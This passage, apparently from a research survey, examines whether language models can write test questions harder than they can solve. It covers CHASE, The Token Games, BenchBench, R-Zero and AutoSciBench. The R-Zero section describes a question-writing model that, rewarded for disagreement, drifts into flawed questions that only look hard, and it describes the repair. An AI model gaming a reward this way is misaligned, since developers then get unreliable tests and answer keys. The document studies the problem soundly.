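The experiment did not measure the difficulty of GPT-4o's problems, because it did not include any attempts to solve them. We therefore can't conclude that GPT-4o tried to write hard problems and produced medium ones. Taken literally, the labels even imply that its problems were harder than LeetCode's.

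A more likely explanation is that the labels depend on how a problem is presented. The researchers had removed or reworded the numerical limits in the LeetCode problems. Those limits affect difficulty, because an obvious but slow method may work on a list of 100 numbers and fail on a list of 100,000. When GPT-4o wrote its own problems, it was instructed to include large inputs and tight limits. All 385 of those problems also came from just 21 LeetCode titles, so the 384 matching labels amount to far fewer than 384 independent judgements. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's labels are unreliable, but it doesn't show how hard the model's own problems are.

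The admission test study by Wang and colleagues has a better standard of comparison, since the test supplies the difficulty levels. They measured agreement with those levels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and mistaking an easy question for a hard one counts four times as much as missing by one level. GPT-4.1 scored 0.578 at its best setting, and ConvBERT, a small model the researchers had trained for the task, scored 0.625.

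With default settings and no examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.447 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.197. GPT-5.4 labeled 92% of the medium questions easy. Yet its labels preserved much of the order of difficulty, with a rank correlation to the true levels of 0.404, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.503. Much of its error therefore came from where it set the boundaries between levels. A developer might get better results by asking such a model which of two questions is harder than by asking whether a question is Hard.

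### Why would judges prefer model-written problems?

*CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that model-written questions are easy. Its training set contains 9,225 problems in eight subjects, nearly half of them in mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the problems, with instructions to make them solvable by a PhD-level expert. A problem entered the set only if both GPT-5 and o4-mini judged it sound and its answer correct.

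The researchers then compared some of these problems with Humanity's Last Exam. They made sets of three maths or physics problems, one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the exam, and shuffled the order. Two other models ranked the problems in each set by overall quality, considering how clear and well posed each problem was and the depth of reasoning it required. First place earned 3 points and last place 1.

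| Judge | GPT-5's problems | Gemini 3 Pro's problems | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.53 | 2.18 | 1.30 |

An average of 1.14 means that o4-mini put the exam's problem last in at least 86% of the sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at least 70%.

Such a ranking can show that the judges found few obvious defects in GPT-5's problems, but not that the problems are harder. Two of the three criteria, clarity and being well posed, may make a problem easier to solve. Reasoning depth is closer to difficulty, but here the judges only gauged it by reading the problems. Ranks also don't show how large a difference is, so an exam problem that was always slightly less clear than the others would always come last.

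The judges may simply have preferred the way models write. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked GPT-5's problems above Gemini 3 Pro's, so it wasn't just favouring its own developer's model. But a general preference for model-written text would still put the human-written problems last. Length may also have mattered, since CHIMERA's problem statements average 211 words and a long statement can look demanding.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, did much worse on the set that the judges ranked lower. It solved 37.5% of CHIMERA but only 7.3% of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The two figures cover different mixes of subjects, though, and the exam's builders had selected questions that leading models failed.

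The solve rates also support CHIMERA more strongly than the judges do. The same small model scored 81% on the 2025 AIME problems, 66% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and 59% on problems from the February 2025 HMMT competition. People wrote all three sets, and all were easier for it than GPT-5's problems. The multiple-choice format makes GPQA-Diamond easier, and wrong answer keys in CHIMERA could account for some of the failures, because no person checked them. But errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap, so a strong generator can probably write problems that are hard for a much weaker model. The results don't show whether it can write problems that are hard for itself, since GPT-5 had to approve every answer in the set.

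## Can a model write questions it cannot answer?

It may seem that no model can write a test that is too hard for itself. The argument for this ceiling is short:

1. Every item needs a correct key.
2. The generator gets the key by solving the question.
3. So the generator can solve every question in the set.

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, accept this argument for the usual procedure, in which a model writes a complex problem and then solves it. Even then, the generator may solve a problem only once in many attempts, so it might still score below 100% on its own test. The set can also be hard for weaker models, as CHIMERA was for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The argument's bigger flaw is that a generator doesn't have to solve the question if it chooses the answer first.

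### Starting from the answer

By starting from the answer, a model can write a question with a correct key that neither it nor any current test-taker can answer. For example, it can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003, then ask which two primes multiply to give 2,021,027. Someone who sees only the product and tries each prime in order will find a factor on the 169th division, and a computer can do all of those divisions instantly. With two primes of 300 digits each, multiplying is still instant, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover the primes in a practical amount of time.

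A model can write a factoring question it cannot answer by multiplying large primes and asking for the factors. The answer key then doesn't require a successful solution, which breaks the link between the generator's solve rate and the pass rate in the selection formula. The developer still has to choose a suitable number of digits, because a question that every test-taker fails can't distinguish between them. A set of such questions also measures only factoring.

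Other generators use the same idea on more varied problems. In *The Token Games*, for example, models set programming puzzles for one another. *ASP-Bench* (2026) is a set of logic, scheduling and graph problems that a coding agent wrote with human oversight. For many of the hard problems, the builders chose a solution first and then added constraints it satisfies, which guarantees the problem is solvable.

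*ReverseMath* (2026) describes a way to do this with existing maths problems. The method hides a number in the question, supplies the old answer as a fact and asks for the hidden number. That number is sure to be a correct answer, but it may not be the only one. Suppose the original problem asks how many 48-seat buses a school needs for 130 pupils. The reversed problem says the school needs three buses and asks how many pupils are going. The answer key says 130, but any number from 97 to 144 fits.

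### A theorem about generated questions

A result from computer science seems to bring back some kind of ceiling on difficulty. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) studied fast programs that generate hard yes-or-no questions together with their answers. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, they proved, under a standard assumption, that any such program misses some of the questions, and that the questions it does produce form an easier problem than the full set.

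The proof needs a few definitions. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

The best-known example is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT question is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Any such choice is a short proof that the answer is "yes". Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every "no", and most computer scientists assume none exists, an assumption written as NP ≠ coNP.

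Suppose a fast program makes some random choices and outputs a question with its correct label, yes or no. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Keep a record of the random choices that led to the question. The record is short because the program is fast.
2. Anyone with the record can rerun the program and confirm that it outputs this question with this label.
3. The record is therefore a short proof of the label, whether the label is yes or no.
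4. If the program could produce every question in an NP-hard problem, every "no" would have a short proof. That contradicts the assumption.

So some questions never appear. Every question that does appear has a short proof of its answer, which puts the task of answering them in both NP and coNP. If NP ≠ coNP, no NP-hard problem is in both classes, so the generated problem is strictly easier in this sense.

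A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a formula. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) generate training formulas with known answers without solving them. For a "yes", they choose the values first and write clauses that fit. For a "no", they take a few variables and include every possible clause that uses all of them. With three variables there are eight such clauses, and any choice of values breaks one of them. They then add other clauses as padding.

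Generating one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula with 250 variables this way takes 9 milliseconds, compared with about 4 seconds when a solver has to supply the labels. But a program could label all these formulas correctly just by looking for eight different clauses on the same three variables, an obvious contradiction that many other unsatisfiable formulas lack. Gal and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation by testing their models on a separate benchmark labeled by a solver.

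### How much does the theorem limit a test?

The theorem's limit is the same for a weak model, a strong model and a simple script, because the proof doesn't depend on how capable the generator is. The theorem therefore doesn't set a ceiling at the generator's own ability.

A problem can also be easier than NP-hard and still be extremely hard. Factoring becomes a yes-or-no problem if we ask whether a number has a prime factor below some limit. The full list of prime factors proves the answer either way, so this problem is in both NP and coNP, like the generated questions in the theorem. Yet no publicly known method solves it quickly on ordinary computers. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out generated questions that no test-taker can answer.

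The questions a model generates could also be trivial. Yehuda and colleagues constructed an artificial NP-hard problem for which any fast generator produces questions that a solver can almost always answer by reading the first symbol. They suspect that many ordinary NP-hard problems have a milder version of this flaw but did not prove it.

NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of the worst questions grows with length, so it is a poor guide to the difficulty of typical ones. Impagliazzo points out in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that a problem can have no fast method that always works and still be solvable on most questions. The blog post *rethinking hueristica* (2024) describes a similar situation today, in which people can solve many NP problems in practice without harming cryptography. Researchers don't know whether the usual worst-case assumptions imply that some NP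 problem is hard on average, which the survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2006) calls a major open question.

The questions a generator fails to produce could be the ones a developer most wants, or rare, odd ones that nobody needs. A practical test also has a limited number of questions, each of limited length, and few tests consist of yes-or-no questions from an NP-hard problem. To find out how hard a particular test is, developers still have to give it to test-takers.

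In the same paper, Yehuda and colleagues trained a neural network to decide whether the results of one database query always include the results of another. A theorem prover labelled a small set of examples, and a program produced 99 variants of each with the same label. The network scored 94.2% on new questions made the same way. It did worse on a set of all 537 million pairs of queries of one small size, where answering "no" every time would have scored over 90%. It did worse still on a balanced set of large queries, though their size may explain part of that drop. The network had learned to exploit the way the researchers generated the questions, and a test built the same way could not reveal this.

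### The method leaves its mark on the questions

Starting from the answer removes one skew but can introduce another. The clearest example is integration, the task of finding a function whose derivative is a given expression. Taking a derivative is a routine procedure, while integrating can be very hard. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used three methods to generate questions:

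- **Forward:** Write a random expression and have SymPy, a computer algebra program, integrate it. Discard the expression if SymPy fails.
- **Backward:** Write a random answer and take its derivative, which becomes the question.
- **By parts:** Write two random functions F and G, with derivatives f and g. The rule ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG gives the integral of Fg whenever the integral of fG is already in the dataset.

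The forward method is limited to questions that SymPy can solve. The backward method avoids this limit by choosing the answer first, and SymPy could solve only 30% of the resulting questions.

But the two methods produced very different questions. Forward questions averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50, while backward questions averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21. Neural networks trained on one kind did badly on the other. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of a network's 50 best candidate answers was correct.

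| Training questions | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Lample and Charton explain that the network trained on backward questions learned that integrating makes expressions shorter, which is usually false for forward questions. It failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin(x), which the backward method almost never produces. To produce even x³ sin(x), a random generator would have to write its exact integral, −x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x), which is very unlikely. A set can therefore contain questions that are too hard for a good solver and still leave out textbook exercises.

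The choice of method can even reverse a ranking. SymPy beats the backward-trained network 100% to 27.5% on forward questions but loses 30% to 99.7% on backward ones. Neither comparison is fair, since SymPy supplied the forward answer keys, which guarantees its 100%, and the network had trained on backward questions. But a developer who had only one of these sets could easily pick the wrong winner. The paper's headline comparison, in which a network beat the commercial program Mathematica 99.6% to 84%, calls for the same caution because all 500 questions were backward ones.

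Training on all three kinds solved most of the transfer problem but didn't guarantee variety. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) and *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) criticise these methods for producing many similar expressions, so that nearly the same question can end up in both the training set and the test. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) describes newer generators that start with an expression with unknown coefficients, then follow the steps of an integration algorithm to find which coefficients make it integrable.

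An answer chosen in advance can also leave clues in the question. To build a SAT formula around a hidden answer, a generator can pick three variables and choose at random among the seven of eight possible clauses that the answer satisfies. Across those seven, each variable appears four times in the form that matches the hidden answer and three times in the opposite form. A solver that sets each variable to match its more common form will therefore be right more often than not.

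*Hiding Satisfying Assignments* proposes hiding two exactly opposite answers. Each variable then appears three times in each form across the six possible clauses, so these counts no longer give a clue to the answer. In experiments with several kinds of solver, these formulas seemed to be as hard as random ones, unlike formulas with one hidden answer. *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* keeps a single hidden answer but changes how often each kind of clause appears.

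### CHASE: many easy steps make a hard question

Most subjects don't have a neat reverse operation like multiplication or differentiation. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau's system, CHASE, instead builds a hard question from small pieces that models can write and check reliably. For mathematics, it works like this:

1. Start with a school problem that has a known answer. Suppose the answer is that Jack has 4 pens.
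2. Have the generator, GPT-4o-mini, write a continuation that relies on this answer without stating it, such as "Jill has three times as many pens as Jack. How many does Jill have?"
3. Give two other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, the short continuation together with the earlier answer. If either gets a different result from the generator, discard the continuation and try again.
4. Join the two problems and remove the first question, so that a test-taker has to work out Jack's total before finding Jill's.
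5. Repeat, up to a chain of eight problems.

The verifiers check the chain one easy link at a time, so the finished problem can be harder than anything they had to solve.

For questions about documents, GPT-4o first writes a question and an answer with several points, then assigns the points to different documents. It also writes similar questions whose answers serve as distractions, and GPT-4o-mini checks that these are irrelevant. GPT-4o then writes the documents one by one, and GPT-4o-mini checks that together they contain every point of the answer and nothing else that would belong in it. A finished item averages about 11 documents, of which three or four are relevant. CHASE also has a programming set, in which a test-taker must write a new function using the right pieces of a large codebase.

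Patel and colleagues compared CHASE with sets that they made by directly prompting a model for challenging problems:

| Model | Documents, CHASE | Documents, direct | Mathematics, CHASE | Mathematics, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 78% | 59.8% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.2% | 81% | 65.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.1% | 73% | 64.2% | 82.5% |

GPT-4o failed nearly half of the document questions it wrote, and GPT-4o-mini scored 48.4% on the mathematics problems it wrote. Wrong answer keys can explain only a little of this, since a manual check of 100 items from each set found six errors in the document questions and seven in the mathematics problems. By contrast, 34 of the 100 mathematics problems produced by direct prompting had errors, such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer. The scores on these problems match 56, 54 and 52 correct answers out of 63, so the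 researchers probably removed most of the faulty ones before scoring.

These results are good evidence against a strict ceiling, but part of the difficulty came from filtering. The researchers discarded about three-quarters of the mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve, which reduced the set from around 1,500 to 500. GPT-4o-mini must therefore have solved at least 1,000 of the original 1,500, or two-thirds, compared with 48.4% of the finished set. The researchers also removed half of the document questions that it answered correctly twice. They filtered the directly prompted sets in the same proportion, so filtering doesn't explain why CHASE was harder. Without filtering, though, CHASE would have been an easier test than the published scores suggest.

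Much of the remaining difficulty in the document and programming sets comes from their length. Document items average about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and programming items about 17,000, and adding more irrelevant material lowered the scores of all four models tested. Length affects some models more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one point behind Gemini 1.5 Pro in mathematics but 27 points behind on the document questions. The document set is a reasonable test of finding scattered information, but that gap does not show a difference in general reasoning ability.

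The mathematics problems are much shorter, at about 255 words, and their difficulty comes from linking several steps. Telling GPT-4o to work through them one sentence at a time raised its score by less than two points. Still, each step was easy enough for small models to check. CHASE can make a question harder by adding steps and distractions, but it gives the generator no way to write a question that depends on an idea the generator doesn't have. All 15 models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models would probably handle long documents and chains of arithmetic much better.

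### Giving the generator more information

Another way around the ceiling is to give the generator information or tools that the test-takers don't have. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo relevant Wikipedia articles and had it write questions and answers from them. The test-takers had to answer without the articles. For mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo wrote Python code to calculate each answer, while the test-takers couldn't use Python. It wrote questions for other languages in English and then used a translation system.

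The researchers also tested what happens without the extra information. They define difficulty as the best model's error rate, so a score of 0 means at least one model answered every question correctly.

| Economics questions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Human-written, from the MMLU benchmark | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 Turbo without Wikipedia | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Wikipedia | 0.321 |

On questions generated without the articles, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both scored 100% and the median model scored 95%, as the ceiling argument predicts for a generator that relies on its own knowledge. On questions generated with the articles, the best model got about a third wrong. Mistakes in the answer key can't explain most of those wrong answers, since a human check found errors in only about 3% of the economics questions.

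Some of the difficulty came from the topics, because AutoBencher searches for topics on which models do badly. When the researchers turned off the part of the search that learns from earlier results, the difficulty of the economics questions fell to 0.206. They also had people write questions on the topics AutoBencher had found, and these sets were still harder than the existing human-written benchmarks. This suggests that the added difficulty came from the topics and not from quirks in how GPT-4 Turbo writes questions.

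Some questions are hard partly because the test-taker has no tools. One question asks how far a carbon isotope ratio in buried organic matter fell below normal around the Permian extinction. GPT-4 Turbo only had to copy the figure from an article, while a test-taker had to remember it. That may be a fair test of detailed knowledge, but much of the difficulty would disappear if the test-taker could search the web, as many current models can. A calculation that is hard unaided may also be trivial for a model that can run Python.

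Li, Kaiyom and colleagues suggest other ways to give the generator an advantage without withholding tools from the test-takers. It could have more computing time than they do, or it could browse the web at random and ask about something it happens to find. Random browsing easily turns up obscure facts that can be hard to find from a question, even with a search engine.

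## Do stronger models write harder questions?

A generator that starts from the answer, or has information the test-takers lack, can write questions beyond its own ability, but it still has to think of good ones. Researchers can test whether more capable models do this better by giving many models the same writing assignment and comparing the results. Stronger models write harder questions over a wide range of ability, but among models of similar strength, skill at answering questions is a poor predictor of how hard a model's own questions are.

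### A tournament of puzzles

In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 models set programming puzzles for one another. Each puzzle is a short Python function, and the solver must find an input that makes it return true. One puzzle requires two whole numbers u and v, with v greater than 10¹⁷, for which u² − 61v² = 1. Finding such numbers is hard, but anyone can check them by running the function.

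In each round, one model, the proposer, is instructed to write the hardest puzzle it can, along with a sample solution. If the sample solution fails, the opponent gets the point. If it works, the opponent tries the puzzle without seeing the solution, and the proposer scores only if the opponent fails. A duel lasts 14 rounds, and the models take turns as proposer. Each pair of models played six duels, 918 in all, so each model wrote 714 puzzles. The tournament cost about $2,400.

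GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its rounds as proposer, and GPT-4o won 0.1% (one puzzle out of 714). These figures depend partly on the opponents, so Henniger and Poesia also had the same three models attempt every model's valid puzzles outside the duels. One of the three, Grok 4 Fast, had also competed in the tournament. The last column of the table gives the three solvers' combined solve rate, which is the best measure of how hard each model's puzzles were.

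| Model | Solved opponents' valid puzzles | Own sample solution failed | Won as proposer | Common solvers' solve rate on its puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 6% | 60% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 10% | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 5% | 17% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89% | 66% | 10% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 4% | 29% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 11% | 34% | 54% |
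| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 52% | 12% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 3% | 2% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 75% | 0.1% | 96% |

Models that were better at solving puzzles also tended to be better at proposing them, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across all 18 models. Among the clear exceptions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved more of its opponents' puzzles than Gemini 3.1 Pro did but wrote much easier ones.

Models that are more successful at proposing also tend to score higher on human-written benchmarks. The rank correlation ranged from 0.57 for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, to 0.90 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. The models' overall tournament ratings also correlated with benchmark scores, at 0.69 to 0.84. Henniger and Poesia write that all 15 correlations in their main check survive a strict correction for running many tests, but their own figures show that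 five do not. All 15 do stay significant when any single model is left out, so a positive relationship is likely, though its exact strength is uncertain.

The paper also concludes that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them, because even GPT-5.5 won only 38% of its rounds as proposer while solving 98% of its opponents' puzzles. The scoring makes this comparison misleading. A proposer with a valid puzzle wins only if the opponent fails to solve it. If every model solved 98% of the valid puzzles, proposers could win at most 2% of rounds on average, however good their puzzles were.

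GPT-5.5's two reasoning settings offer a better comparison because the model is the same. With low reasoning effort, it still solved 89% of its opponents' puzzles, but the share of its own sample solutions that failed rose from 10% to 66%. This suggests that writing a hard puzzle with a correct solution takes more reasoning than solving a typical one.

### A working solution without solving the puzzle

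Requiring a sample solution seems to limit a puzzle's difficulty to the proposer's own ability again. The rule excludes any puzzle the proposer fails to solve, including some good ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the puzzle about u² − 61v² = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. It recalled the right theory but made a multiplication error in its sample solution, so the puzzle never reached the opponent. A test built under this rule would lose some of its hardest questions to similar errors.

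But a proposer can also choose the solution first and build the puzzle around it. Henniger and Poesia had each model try to solve its own valid puzzles without its notes. GPT-5.4 solved only 83%, so about one in six was too hard for it, at least on that attempt. The rule therefore admits every puzzle the proposer can construct an answer for, which for a strong proposer includes many it can't solve.

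The strongest proposers relied heavily on operations that are easy to carry out and hard to undo. In one GPT-5.4 puzzle, six lines of code conceal the task of factoring a large number. Almost half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, which scrambles an input so that it is hard to recover, and about half of GPT-5.5's involved cryptography. The common solvers solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles but 94% of those about manipulating digits. Choosing such operations takes knowledge, but a model that does this well may not be as good at writing hard questions about medicine or history.

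Running the code also can't confirm that a puzzle is hard in the intended way. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a puzzle about numbers that a form of encryption leaves unchanged. Its sample solution was a 12-digit number that takes some number theory to find, but GPT-5.5 gave 1, which is also a correct answer.

### Cautious and ambitious proposers

Opponents solved 56% of all the puzzles, and the sample solution failed for another 28%. The mix of these two kinds of failure varies widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5's sample solutions nearly always worked, but opponents solved 95% of its puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash attempted harder puzzles, and over half of its sample solutions failed.

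A cautious generator produces a sound but easy test set, while an ambitious one produces harder questions but needs a reliable verifier. In The Token Games, running the puzzle catches every wrong solution. In a subject without such a check, many of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong solutions could have ended up in the answer key.

Proposers could see the earlier puzzles and their outcomes, and this feedback made their later puzzles somewhat harder but also more often invalid. Opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles from the first round of each duel but only 490 from the last. Nearly half of this drop came from invalid puzzles, whose sample solutions failed; these rose from 207 to 254. The rest came from valid puzzles that the opponent failed to solve, which rose from 117 to 174. The common solvers attempted only valid puzzles, and they also found the later ones harder. The solve rate fell by 0.8 percentage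 points per round for the weakest, Grok 4 Fast, and by 0.3 for the strongest, GPT-5.4 Nano.

### BenchBench: writing an ordinary test

Zheng and colleagues gave their generators an assignment closer to ordinary test writing. They summarised the topics and terminology of four existing benchmarks, which cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Including Chinese versions and versions that involve images, there were nine variants. Six models wrote a set for every variant, and two more wrote sets for one variant. The researchers instructed the models to meet quotas for topics, question formats and five levels of declared difficulty, and to include some questions designed to expose models' weaknesses.

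The generators produced 16,669 questions, and a panel of at least ten models answered them. Programs graded most of the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the 22% that needed judgement. Automatic checks, including a model that looked for ambiguity and wrong answer keys, removed about 11% of the questions.

The researchers then gave each generator a design score. The score rises with the average discrimination of the generator's questions. It falls with the share of questions that the checks removed and the share that weaker models answered correctly more often than stronger ones. The rank correlation between this score and the generators' own success at answering questions was only 0.37.

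The correlation is calculated across models rather than questions, so it is much less informative than the size of the dataset suggests. A value of 0.37 is consistent with a comparison of only six models. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the true relationship could be anything from absent to strong.

BenchBench's other headline figure has the same weakness. Generators with more rejected questions had lower discrimination among the questions that remained, with a correlation of −0.62, but this shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5-mini. That model had the fewest rejected questions (3.5%) and the highest average discrimination (0.30), while Qwen3-Next had the most rejected (14.1%) and the lowest discrimination (0.19). Zheng and colleagues infer that many sets look hard because their questions are flawed. This is plausible, since flawed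 questions add noise to the scores and some will escape the checks.

The ranking of generators also changed with the subject. Qwen3-Next, the worst generator overall by discrimination, was the best on computer science questions in Chinese.

The counts of rejected questions are better evidence because they cover thousands of questions. The checks removed 4% of the questions the generators labelled easiest and 20% of those they labelled hardest. Such labels are a poor guide to measured difficulty, but the pattern matches what the selection formula predicts when hard questions are less likely to pass.

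### Why the two studies differ

The Token Games rewards a model for stumping its opponent, while BenchBench asks for a mix of easy and hard questions and rewards those that separate strong models from weak ones. A fairly easy question can separate them well. The panel answered 81% to 86% of each generator's retained questions correctly, so none of the sets was hard.

The studies also check questions differently. A Python program can confirm a sample solution with certainty, whereas BenchBench relies partly on models to spot wrong answer keys and grade answers. Those models' mistakes add noise to the design score, which would tend to weaken any correlation with ability.

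The range of models tested probably matters most. Across all 18 models in The Token Games, which range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the rank correlation between solving and proposing is 0.81. Among the seven that solved between 85% and 92% of their opponents' valid puzzles, it is about −0.2. BenchBench's six main generators were closer in age and ability, and half were small or fast versions such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A weak correlation among them is compatible with a strong one over a wider range.

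Before either study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared language and image models with people and found that the models often matched or beat people at producing content but did worse on tests of understanding it. This gap could explain why GPT-5.4 failed to solve some of its own puzzles, but the model may simply have lacked information it had when it wrote them. Similarly, someone who multiplies two large primes understands the resulting factoring problem but can't solve it without their notes.

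### Rewarding difficulty without a trusted key

Developers can prompt or train a model to write harder questions. But if the training reward doesn't depend on the questions being valid, the model may produce flawed questions that only look hard.

R-Zero, the training method in which one copy of a small model writes maths questions for another, is the clearest example. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, sample ten answers to each question and calculate p, the share that match the most common answer. The question writer's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

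1 − 2 × |p − ½|

A question gets the full reward of 1 when five of its ten answers agree, and 0.2 when nine agree. The most common answer is then treated as correct.

To see how the questions changed, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. They tested the first-round solver on all three samples so that differences in solver ability could not affect the comparison.

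| Round | First-round solver's score | Accuracy of the majority-vote keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 79% |
| 2 | 53% | 69% |
| 3 | 47% | 63% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder and the keys less reliable. GPT-4o surely made mistakes too, probably more on harder questions, so the true fall in key accuracy could be smaller than 16 points. The solver's falling score is also ambiguous, because the solver and GPT-4o may answer an unclear question differently without either being wrong.

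Li and colleagues' October 2026 diagnosis makes this second explanation more likely. They found a drop in valid questions, and agreement filtering made it worse. When they extended R-Zero to ten rounds, the majority answer was right only 2% of the time, even on the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol judged valid. The solver averaged 34.6% on seven maths benchmarks, down from 46.2% before any of this training.

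The reward helps explain the unreliable keys. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* points out that a majority vote is least reliable on questions where the solver is uncertain, and those are the questions that methods like R-Zero reward. In the paper's human check of generated questions about images, raters found that 24% of majority-vote keys and 18% of keys from a model judge were wrong. When a model instead listed the facts in an image and a fixed program calculated the answer from them, only 6% of the keys were wrong. However, this method limits the generator to questions that someone has written a template for.

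### Teaching the solver to reject bad questions

Li and colleagues tried to fix R-Zero by rewarding validity directly. They first trained the solver to reply "invalid" to flawed questions. The question writer then lost reward whenever more than half of the solver's responses were "invalid". From the fourth round on, between 94.5% and 97.5% of the questions were valid, and the solver kept its gains for all ten rounds.

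GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions, and it also judged the final questions. The question writer may therefore have learned to match GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments, including any mistakes. Still, the solver's better scores on independent benchmarks suggest that the improvement was real.

The stricter check also rejects valid questions. On 297 held-out questions, the final solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones and, judging by its overall accuracy, about 40% of the valid ones. If the valid questions it rejects are mostly hard, the repair brings back truncation.

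The answer keys also remained a problem. In the tenth round, the majority answer, which served as the key, was right on only 55% of the valid questions, so a test built from them would be nearly useless. These experiments used models with only three or four billion parameters. A frontier model would write and answer questions far better, but a reward for disagreement would give it the same incentive.

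### AutoSciBench: revising tasks until a model fails

In a more encouraging case, *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write scientific data analysis tasks. Each generator planned a task, prepared the data files, worked out the answer and then attempted the task several times in separate runs. If a model judge found the task too easy or its answer hard to verify, the generator revised it, for up to ten rounds. Each generator produced 50 tasks in each of three fields and used its notes on earlier tasks to guide later ones.

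Most of the first drafts were easy, even though both generators were strong models. One question was how many original molecules a set of DNA sequencing data contained. Each molecule carried a short tag, so a solver only had to count the distinct tags. The revised version added copying errors like those in real sequencing, so some tags differed only because of an error. All three attempts failed because they counted the faulty tags as separate molecules. Since the generator adds the errors itself, it can supply the true count without solving the harder version.

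In materials science, the notes on earlier tasks lowered the solver's success rate on Claude Opus 4.8's tasks from 66.7% to 35.0%.

Ten models then attempted the finished tasks. The table compares their scores with those on the human-written benchmarks the generators started from. It also shows two model judges' ratings of how verifiable the tasks are, from 1 to 5. There are no comparable scores for the human-written imaging tasks, which require a model to grade the answers.

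| Field and author | Average of ten models | Best model | Judged verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, people | 79.8% | 98.0% | 2.43 |
| Biology, Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.4% | 81.0% | 3.08 |
| Biology, GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.1% | 96.0% | 4.08 |
| Materials, people | 95.7% | 97.7% | 4.76 |
| Materials, Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 90.0% | 3.49 |
| Materials, GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 96.0% | 3.93 |
| Medical imaging, people | – | – | 2.38 |
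| Medical imaging, Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.1% | 82.6% | 2.99 |
| Medical imaging, GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.5% | 90.0% | 3.60 |

The paper's summary reports that generated tasks lowered the average score by 22.4 points in biology and 25.5 in materials science, which are the figures for tasks written by Claude Opus 4.8. Tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol lowered it by 5.7 points in biology and 18.1 in materials science.

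GPT-5.6 Sol was generally the better solver, so here too the stronger model wrote the easier questions. However, the comparison reflects more than writing skill, because each generator's own failures were also used to judge when its tasks were hard enough.

Kim and colleagues also report that the generated tasks received higher average quality ratings than the human-written ones in all three fields. However, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the generated tasks, also did the rating. The average also combines verifiability with usefulness and suitability for an AI agent. In materials science, the generated tasks scored higher overall but lower on verifiability, which matters most for a correct answer key. Claude Opus 4.8's tasks were harder than GPT-5.6 Sol's in every field but also less verifiable, so some of their extra difficulty may come from unclear questions or wrong answer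 keys.

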